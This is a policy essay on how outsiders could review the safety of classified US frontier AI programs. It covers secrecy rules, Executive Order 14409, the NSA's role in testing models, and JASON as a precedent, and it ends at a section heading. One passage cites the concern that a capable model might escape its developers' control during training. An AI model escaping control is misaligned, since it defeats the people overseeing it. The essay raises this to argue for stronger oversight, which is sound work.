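# Independent safety review of classified AI development: JASON, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel as models

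## What secrecy removes and what an outside reviewer would have to supply

In an independent safety review of classified AI development, people who do not answer to a secret AI program's managers would examine whether its systems could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards are adequate. The program, run by a government agency or a contractor, would build or test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the law would keep its existence, methods or results secret. American officials have used outside reviewers for other secret or dangerous technologies since the 1940s. Four of those bodies are natural candidates to imitate: JASON, a panel of scientists with security clearances; Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy; the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board; and NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

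Washington has been moving closer to classified AI development for some time. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for such a program. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on cybersecurity and frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*). In a memo made public the same month, he told security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

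When a company says its public model is safe, outsiders can challenge that claim without the company's permission. Researchers can test the model and publish the failures they find. Journalists can interview employees. A plaintiff can ask a court to order the company to release internal documents, and a customer who has a problem with the model can complain or leave.

Classification removes most of this. A researcher cannot query a model whose existence is secret, and an employee who describes it to a reporter risks prosecution. An agency that receives a records request may refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist if their existence is itself secret. Judges largely defer to the executive branch on such matters, as the law professor Ashley Deeks observes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Any customers the program has are other agencies.

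Some checks survive: congressional committees, inspectors general, the government's own lawyers, and employees who report wrongdoing. Deeks expects AI to weaken these too, because even the programmers of an AI system often cannot trace how it reached a result, so one black box sits inside another. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that Congress knows how to demand notice of separate events, such as a covert operation, but an AI system may run continuously, and legislators would first have to decide which of its decisions or failures they wanted to be told about. Patel also asks whether members and their staffs could evaluate the material if they got it.

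Deeks and Patel write mainly about how agencies use AI and whether that use is lawful. With frontier AI, the risks begin earlier, during development. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer could misuse the model, before anyone outside the project had used it, and that a capable enough model might escape its makers' control during training. A reviewer who starts work only when the system goes into service may be too late to prevent these harms.

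Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, argues for outside criticism in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Kokotajlo predicts that in a secret AGI project, only a few dozen people would work on finding out whether the newest models can be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and the White House would hesitate to bring in experts because each one might leak. This forecast concerns a company's project known to a few officials, and no such project is available to test it against. Still, the incentive Kokotajlo describes is familiar, and legal penalties for talking would strengthen it. Kokotajlo recommends giving at least ten thousand outside researchers access and publishing a safety case, a written argument for why the developers think the system is safe enough.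 A classified program could not be nearly that open, but cleared reviewers could supply some of the missing criticism if secrecy rules allowed them access.

### How the secrecy system controls access

The US government classifies most of its secrets under a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorized official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. A company's own research therefore stays outside the order until the government contracts for the work or takes control of it.

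The official then picks a level according to the damage expected from a leak, which is "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Officials may not classify anything in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency, error or embarrassment. That ban matters for safety because a failed test is embarrassing to the agency that ran it. But the people best placed to notice a violation already have access to the secret, and few classification decisions get individual thought. According to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify in 2017, the last year with usable figures. They also reported 49 million derivative decisions, in which someone carries an existing classification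 over into a new document.

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is an official finding that they may be trusted with information up to a given level. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Even then, they can see a particular file only if its holder agrees that their work requires it, a condition called need to know. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) states that a clearance "is not sufficient".

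Suppose a computer scientist at a national laboratory holds a Top Secret clearance and hears that another agency is testing a powerful model. She may know more about the relevant failures than anyone on the program, but she lacks the required "need to know" unless someone has assigned her to work on it. The people who could assign her are usually the program's managers or their superiors, so reviewers without a legal right of access depend on the goodwill of the people they review. Even an agency willing to share a document may be unable to, because the agency that produced it can mark it so that nobody passes it on without permission.

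Special access programs tighten the rule further. Unless the President authorizes someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may create one: the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. They must find either that a statute requires the program or both that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. They then limit access to a "reasonably small" number of people. The limits can apply even to the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the whole classification system. An agency head may restrict that office's access to its director and one colleague, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs.

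Congress has secured better terms for itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces*, the Pentagon may not begin a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. Since 2021, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* has also barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting those committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. But the Secretary may leave details out of a required report on national security grounds and give them only to the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee. A parallel section of the U.S. Code lets the head of the nuclear weapons agency do the same and also waive the waiting period. Two legislators per committee can ask hard questions, but they are poorly placed to examine a frontier model.

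Nuclear secrets follow a separate law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers Restricted Data, which is information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. The Energy Department reads the Act to mean that Restricted Data is "born classified", so an official doesn't have to classify it, as one must with ordinary secrets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's director of classification decides otherwise. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary may also apply the label to work that private citizens did without a government contract. Access again depends on an investigation, in this case of a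 person's "character, associations, and loyalty", according to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*.

Secrets about AI would fall mostly under the executive order. But a test of whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon could easily produce Restricted Data, and its reviewers would need to qualify under both systems. Acting alone, a President can rewrite an executive order but not a statute, so reviewers whose access rested on an order could lose it without a vote in Congress.

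### Safety review and its neighbors

Government already does a good deal of checking inside secret programs, but most of it serves purposes other than safety review. Auditors check where the money went. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, may inspect the financial records of federal advisory committees. Legal overseers check whether officials obeyed the law. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for example, examine the ground rules for warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. Regulators set binding conditions and can withhold permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, may not license a civilian reactor until the applicant agrees in writing to keep uncleared people away from Restricted Data. Security inspectors look for leaks, and the Information Security Oversight Office makes on-site visits to see how agencies protect classified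 information.

A program could satisfy all of these people and still train a model that its staff cannot control. Safety review is the separate job of asking what could go seriously wrong and whether the precautions would hold. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does this for the Energy Department's weapons sites, examining dangers to workers and the public. This work is also hard to assign to lawyers. Deeks argues in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* that AI tools shift power within agencies from lawyers to engineers. The same shift would leave a legal overseer of AI development dependent on other people's technical judgments.

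Not every safety office is an outside reviewer. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a secret AGI project to have internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models. These safeguards are strong, arguably stronger than anything the four historical bodies had. But Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership, so its members would be answerable for the project's success. An outside reviewer cannot have that responsibility.

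### Five tests

Five things determine whether a body could do the job, and readers can check each one in the body's statute or record.

Reviewers' independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, and whether the program's managers can dismiss them or end their work. A body that is independent by statute may still lose its budget after an unwelcome report, so how it has been treated in practice matters as much as the statute.

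*Access* depends on whether the law requires the program to let reviewers see the documents, sites and people they ask for, and whether anyone has ever refused. Reviewers' clearances prove very little about access, because cleared reviewers can still be denied information if they have no need to know it.

*Competence* can be judged by how many of the members and staff have worked on the technology under review, and by whether they have run their own tests or only read the program's results. With AI, this is perhaps the most doubtful of the five, because many of the people with the right experience work for the companies that build the models.

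*Influence* depends on what the program's leaders must do when reviewers object. They might be free to ignore the objection, or they might have to answer it in writing by a fixed date or stop work. How they responded to past objections is a better guide to the reviewers' influence than what the rules require.

*Disclosure* concerns who outside the program learns what the reviewers found, and whether anyone publishes an unclassified version. Without some disclosure, the public has to trust the reviewers as blindly as it would have to trust the program if there were no review.

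The tests conflict, because an agency will show more to reviewers it chose itself, and still more to reviewers who publish nothing.

Federal advisory committees, the government's standard form for outside advice, do well on the test of disclosure and badly on the rest. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies, broadly, to any group that the President or an agency sets up or controls in order to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. The text of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2024), requires committees to open their meetings to the public and keep detailed minutes. The agency head can close a session by making a written determination with reasons, but the committee must then issue a summary of its activities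 at least once a year.

The Act is weaker on independence. It calls for safeguards against improper influence by the appointing authority, but a federal officer must call or approve every meeting, must attend or chair it, and may adjourn it. That officer also approves most committees' agendas. Members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints, which does not guarantee technical skill. The Act gives them no right to see an agency's secrets, and their advice is not binding unless a statute or the President provides otherwise. The Act also exempts committees that serve the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's own committees on security grounds. An AI program in the intelligence agencies could therefore have an advisory panel that is not subject even to the Act's rules on openness.

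### Four bodies and what they stand outside

JASON is a group of scientists with security clearances who work as contractors on studies that government agencies commission. Its members choose their own colleagues, and as of December 2020 most of their reports were classified or otherwise restricted, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The MITRE Corporation, which administered the group at the time, is a nonprofit that runs several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which work for agencies under long-term agreements. JASON's members are not on the government's staff, but their studies depend on government funding because each one needs an agency to commission and pay for it.

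The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, oversaw the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977. As part of Congress, it was outside the executive branch. Deeks has proposed a new joint committee for AI, with a permanent staff.

The Safety Board describes itself as an independent organization within the executive branch that advises the President and the Secretary of Energy. It is separate from the Energy Department, which runs the weapons sites, and from the department's contractors.

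Of the four bodies, NASA's panel is the closest to the agency it reviews. Congress created it after the Apollo fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* describes it as a senior advisory committee that reports to the agency's Administrator and to Congress. It meets under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Its members are not part of the engineering teams or management whose decisions they examine, but they do advise NASA.

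How much distance a reviewer needs from the AI program would depend on who ran it. If the Energy Department trained a frontier model at one of its laboratories, a board like the Safety Board would be clearly outside the program. If the White House directed the effort across several departments, the board would be in the same branch of government as the program, under the President who was in charge of it.

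## The case for relying on the government's own evaluators

The people who test frontier models for the US government today all work for the President, and supporters of that arrangement see little reason to bring in anyone else, largely because of the skill the government already has. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, has spent decades learning how to break into computers. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a report for Axios, VandeHei (2026) calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the top models, or attack them deliberately to find weaknesses. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, and some of their best tools have long been highly classified. A panel of professors who had never seen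 those tools would struggle to say whether a model's hacking skills were new.

Whoever tests a secret model also needs a building that can hold it safely and enough computing power to run it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, calls for a plan to provide high-security computing centers and a test range for AI. Outside reviewers would have to borrow these facilities or persuade Congress to pay for their own.

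Leaks are another danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Each additional body that holds copies gives them another target. Supporters can also cite a recent success. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The matter stayed secret for months, until the NSA publicly warned organizations to upgrade their encryption. VandeHei calls the government's handling smart and proactive.

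The added risk of a leak from a few reviewers depends on how many people already know the secret. If everyone with access is equally likely to leak, fifteen reviewers would raise the expected number of leaks by 1.5 percent in a program of 1,000 people, but by 30 percent in a program of 50. Reviewers might be riskier than staff because they go home to universities and companies, though a program could make them work on site and leave their notes there. The leak argument is therefore fairly weak against a small panel reviewing a large program and much stronger when the program is tiny, although a tiny program also has the fewest insiders to notice a mistake.

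Supporters also worry that if an outside panel approved a model that later failed, the agency head could blame the panel. The White House memorandum traces public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" and keeps agency heads answerable for how their people use AI. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, also promises clear lines of accountability. That concern is a reasonable argument against giving outsiders the final decision. It is less persuasive as an argument against letting them review models, because an agency head who has read a critical report is, if anything, easier to hold responsible.

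### Executive Order 14409

The present system rests on Executive Order 14409, which the President signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a way of testing companies' models: the Treasury, Defense (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult several White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

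Their first task was to create a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests that measure how capable a model is in cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term any other way, so a company cannot tell from the public text whether its model qualifies. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and others at the Defense Department. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

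The departments' second task was to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A company finishing a new model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as businesses that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model, so on paper the company may refuse at any stage.

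Because the 30 days are tied to a planned release, a model that a company keeps for its own use might never be reviewed. The company may ask about a model still under development but doesn't have to, so the review could miss harms that begin during training. A review that depends on a planned release would also suit a classified program badly, even if the framework applied, because the program's model would probably never leave government.

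The tests also measure only what a model can do in cyber operations, which is just part of what a safety review has to cover. The Congressional Research Service sees the order, which came with no new funding, as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. It also says the voluntary design could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

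The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. Even so, CAISI had been issuing public reports on some of its assessments. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them, days after the President signed the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) observes that an intelligence agency now makes the final determination, where a civilian body like NIST might have done so. CAISI still has some role, since the companies took their encryption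 findings to it as well as to the NSA. But NIST, which regularly publishes standards, has lost the lead to an agency that publishes very little.

### The secret framework and the models held back

The departments met their deadline of August 1. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House has kept the framework from the public even though only its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The rules against classifying information to hide error or embarrassment therefore do not help anyone who wants to read the unclassified framework.

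Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while officials and companies worked on secret safety measures.

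De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some test details secret, but objects to hiding everything else. De Mooy points out that officials have for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. They could likewise name the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review, and publish how many models they reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended. None of this information would be of much use to a spy. The usual case for cleared evaluators supports keeping test questions and technical findings secret, but it is not much of a reason to withhold the number of models that failed.

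The system has also been less voluntary than the order's wording suggests. De Mooy writes that over the summer an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. On December 6, VandeHei reported in Axios that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, occasionally slowing them down. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The report names neither the models nor its sources, so it is hard to tell whether the "several models" include the summer cases.

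If Axios is right, supporters have good evidence that government evaluators can block models. That would be more influence than many advisory bodies get. But no outsider can check whether the evaluators stopped the right models or how many dangerous ones they let through. The products they stopped also belonged to private companies, so the agencies did not have to give up projects of their own.

### The Super Intelligence Force

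In October the President also chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Associated Press reports in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead in AI and Americans benefit. Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others.

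According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability".

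Most of the work announced so far concerns companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael is building a system through which AI developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

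The science advisers' report could come closer to safety review, especially under its third heading. Those advisers can study a question for the President, but they have no right to inspect a secret program. Clayton is also an awkward choice to oversee reviewers of intelligence programs because, as Director of National Intelligence, he supervises the agencies that might build classified models and is one of the few officials who may create a special access program. It will be useful to see in February whether the task force recommends any reporting duty for the government's own developers.

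### The NSA director's two jobs

The most specific criticism of the order comes from *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal by Mingyan Liu. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". If the director gets the standard wrong, no one with the right expertise is in a position to catch the mistake.

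The order's wording is slightly less clear than this. Three departments jointly develop the tests and determine the threshold, but the order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. That could mean the choice of threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The ambiguity makes little practical difference, because the NSA helps design the tests on any reading, and everyone the director must consult also works for the President.

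A review threshold that is too high would get less attention than one that is too low. Developers have every reason to complain when the government delays their harmless models, but a developer whose dangerous model escapes review has no reason to object. Outside reviewers would be most useful for catching thresholds that are too high.

The NSA also has an interest in how its tests turn out. Spies can use a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and the White House memorandum tells security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". The NSA is therefore testing a tool it wants, and its engineers might be tempted to treat a worrying result as a problem to fix later, even if they wouldn't falsify one.

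Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists names four candidates: one of MITRE's centers, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud-computing services that outside assessors have examined. Separately, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. At the time of De Mooy's article, about 100 organizations had early access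 under unpublished criteria.

This would be an improvement for the task Liu has in mind, checking the standards used to judge companies' models. The assessors would have the clearances and much of the skill needed, and they would gain nothing if a particular company's model passed. A second technical team might notice that a benchmark was too easy, or that the testers had failed to get the best performance out of a model. Liu admits that another step would take time and money but thinks the centers' existing contracts make that manageable.

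The centers may not be independent of the government. The Federation of American Scientists counts their working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage because the centers could start quickly, but the centers also depend on those relationships for income. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on Liu's list. Under federal contracting rules, an agreement with such a center lasts at most five years, and the sponsor reviews the center before deciding whether to renew. A center that told the NSA its threshold was badly wrong would be criticizing a customer, in some cases its main one.

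FFRDCs sometimes tell their sponsors unwelcome things, and federal rules require them to work objectively. The proposal's weakness is that the NSA would decide how to respond to their findings and whether to keep hiring them. Congress could reduce that control by paying the assessors through a separate fund or by choosing centers that another department sponsors. It could also require the NSA to answer the findings in writing.

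### When the government is the developer

So far the government has tested models built by others. An NSA team that examines an Anthropic model is an outsider in the most important sense, because it does not answer to Anthropic's managers or share in the company's profits. If the NSA built the model itself, the same team would be checking its colleagues' work. It would have the same clearances and equipment, but the director who received its report would also be responsible for the project's success.

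Policy now allows this second situation. The White House memorandum gives preference to commercial and open-source systems, but where those don't meet security or mission needs, agencies may customize a system themselves or "develop AI technologies internally". The memorandum doesn't limit the size of such a system, though an agency could use this permission for something far short of frontier AI.

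The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, meaning that a system can be monitored and corrected when necessary. The Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence must write standard testing methods, which two White House officials review before publication. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may well contain more. In the public text, though, everyone who writes, applies or reviews a test works in the executive branch. The memorandum also creates a reserve of AI experts from outside government to support federal efforts when needed, but it gives them no authority to examine a program on their own initiative.

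The memorandum may weaken one existing check, a company's ability to withdraw an unsafe model. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is reasonable, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of a war. But it also means that a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model it had sold to the military could not withdraw it without persuading the agency using it.

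Public criticism of the memorandum has mostly been about rights. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional protections. That concern is serious, but it is more a matter for legal oversight than for safety review.

Contractors make it harder to tell independent reviewers from insiders. If a company trains a classified model to the Defense Department's specifications, the department's testers are independent of the company, but the department ordered the model and may have promised it to commanders by a certain date. For safety review, the testers are closer to insiders. Using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) would not automatically solve this, because several of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories are FFRDCs and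 would be natural places to build such a model.

### Inspectors general

Federal departments already have inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created most of these posts. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the NSA each have one, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a group. They are obvious candidates to check a program the government runs itself.

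The government's own evaluators have better access than most outsiders could hope for. The law entitles an inspector general to the agency's records, and a program manager cannot withhold them just by deciding that the inspector general's office has no need to know. However, the Secretary of Defense may stop an audit or investigation that touches intelligence matters or would seriously threaten national security, and the Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Congress gets notice when either official uses this power, so a few legislators could at least follow up on a blocked investigation.

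Their independence has limits as well. The President appoints the inspectors general of the major departments, with the Senate's consent, and may dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once, including the Defense Department's, without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. An inspector general would probably weigh the risk of dismissal before criticizing an AI project the President favored.

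The bigger difficulty is technical competence. The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires the President to choose inspectors general for their ability in fields such as accounting, law, management analysis and investigations, but it does not list computer science. Inspectors general can hire technical experts, and they do examine AI. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general audited how the department governed its AI projects and protected their data. That audit was useful, but judging whether a frontier model would behave safely under pressure is a quite different task.

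Inspectors general may be more useful for receiving complaints. An employee of an intelligence agency can bring an "urgent concern" to one, who can start a process that takes it to the congressional intelligence committees. The legal definition covers serious problems in how an intelligence activity is run but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A hidden test failure ought to qualify, but a dispute over whether a model is safe enough might not if the model's managers could present it as a disagreement about policy.

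De Mooy suggests a modest role of this sort, in which the authority that reviews models would have to notify an inspector general or Congress whenever it failed to report. Congress could extend that duty to the government's own models. An inspector general could then check whether a program had run the tests it promised and whether anyone had changed the results. To judge whether the tests were the right ones, the office would need scientists who understood the model and did not work for the program.

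## A panel of cleared scientists: JASON

JASON could probably start work on a secret AI model sooner than the other three bodies, because an agency can commission a study from it without waiting for a new law. Agencies have been bringing it classified problems for more than sixty years. In the *Nature* article *JASON past, present, and future*, Finkbeiner (2011) described the group as the world's most independent defence science advisers.

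A group of physicists founded JASON in 1960, three years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They wanted younger scientists to help with defense problems, as an older generation had done in the Second World War. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one founder, suggested naming the group after the hero of Greek myth. Theoretical physicists still predominate, but the members also include biologists, chemists, mathematicians and computer scientists. *The Jasons*, Finkbeiner's history of the group, counts roughly a hundred members over the years, including 11 Nobel laureates and 43 members of the National Academy of Sciences.

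Most members are professors who do this work part-time, which gives them unusual freedom. An agency that dislikes a report cannot block their promotions, and a member it never hires again still has a laboratory and a salary. Their security clearances let them work on problems that their university colleagues cannot see. Russell Hemley, a physicist and chemist who chaired the group in 2019, told an interviewer in a story carried by WAMC, a public radio station, that its mix of talents often produced "very different, very original perspectives."

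The members also choose who joins them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this stops officials from skewing studies by appointing political allies or people of doubtful qualifications. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, wanted to select three new members. JASON refused, and DARPA ended a contract that had lasted 42 years. According to the Nautilus Institute, JASON then had 50 members and received $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies. Three months later, the Pentagon office that supervised DARPA became JASON's new sponsor.

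### From question to report

Once an agency has agreed to pay for a study, the MITRE Corporation handles the administration. *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, HigherGov's listing of a May 2026 Pentagon notice, describes JASON as a group of about 70 scholars whose manager must write proposals for sponsors, host at least four meetings a year, provide classified rooms and computers, and coordinate the final reports. The scientists do the analysis themselves, so hiring JASON is different from hiring one of MITRE's own research centers, which Liu proposed for checking AI tests.

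Officials and other experts brief the members, who then work through the problem together, mostly in the summer. Physics Today's *Exploring JASON's past, present, and future* (2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 people who met for six weeks each year in La Jolla, California. Gerald Joyce, the biochemist who was about to become JASON's head, said the biggest challenge was attendance, since many members came only sporadically.

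The finished report goes to the sponsor, which largely decides who else may read it and can withhold even an unclassified report. In 2019 DARPA refused on appeal to release an unclassified 2016 JASON study called "Counterspace." According to the Federation of American Scientists, DARPA said the study was part of its internal deliberations and contained information covered by arms export controls. JASON also holds closed meetings and does not publicize its membership. The Federation has called JASON's impact hard to assess, and any judgment of its record has to rest on the minority of studies that became public.

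### Telling officials they are wrong

In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official with access to President Johnson suggest using a nuclear weapon in Vietnam from time to time to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson and three other scientists, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, were appalled and decided to study whether such weapons would be useful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

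Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* reports that the JASON scientists found no military advantage that would justify the political cost of using nuclear weapons there. They also concluded that if the other side obtained nuclear weapons and used them on American troops, the United States would, in the worst case, lose almost all its ability to fight in Vietnam. They judged that the political effects of using the weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic," according to the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

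Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at the institute that managed JASON at the time, later said that, as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the report. This is one insider's recollection, and nobody can show that Johnson would otherwise have used them. Weinberg also admitted that the conclusions were largely what the four had expected, and that he would not have helped write the report if he hadn't expected them. The study is good evidence that JASON's members would present the Pentagon with an unwelcome argument, but it is a poor example of open-minded inquiry. The public also had to wait to see it, because the Pentagon took 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's request for a copy.

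A 1995 study of nuclear testing came closer to the kind of review a classified AI program would need. The Clinton administration wanted a worldwide ban on nuclear tests and had to decide whether to seek an exception for small ones. Supporters of an exception argued that small tests would help show whether an old or rebuilt warhead still worked.

Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, examined that argument for explosions of different sizes. Tests of up to 500 tons would let scientists study a critical step in the explosion of a weapon's first stage. But they would add to long-term confidence only if they continued indefinitely, and then the treaty would no longer be a true ban. Tests of up to 100 tons would give a partial and possibly misleading picture. For the smallest tests, below the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, engineers would first have to alter the weapon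 drastically, and nobody had made a persuasive case that the results would reveal small changes in the original. Drawing on more than 1,000 past tests, the group judged the existing weapons safe and reliable. It concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban with the usual clause allowing a country to withdraw in an emergency.

The report is dated August 3, and the government cleared its conclusions for release the next day. On August 11 President Clinton announced that the United States would insist on a ban with no exceptions for small explosions (Clinton 1995, *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*). The Independent reported that he had overruled Pentagon advisers. The announcement came eight days after the report, which suggests that the study mattered, though the administration already wanted a ban and France had endorsed a total one on August 10.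 Senators had also been debating money for very small tests, and according to the Congressional Record for September 5, some who wanted a strong deterrent had claimed the JASON team's support for some of the experiments.

In 2009, JASON disappointed another group of weapons advocates when it studied whether the country needed replacement warheads. It found no evidence that aging and past repairs had made the existing warheads riskier to certify, and it thought similar repairs could fix the problems identified so far. Lewis (2009) wrote in *JASON LEP Study* that the idea of replacing warheads was dead, "or it should be." JASON also warned that unstable programs and a worsening work environment threatened the expertise on which every option depended. Reviewers of an AI program might find similar problems in how it is run, which a benchmark would not reveal.

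### The plutonium study

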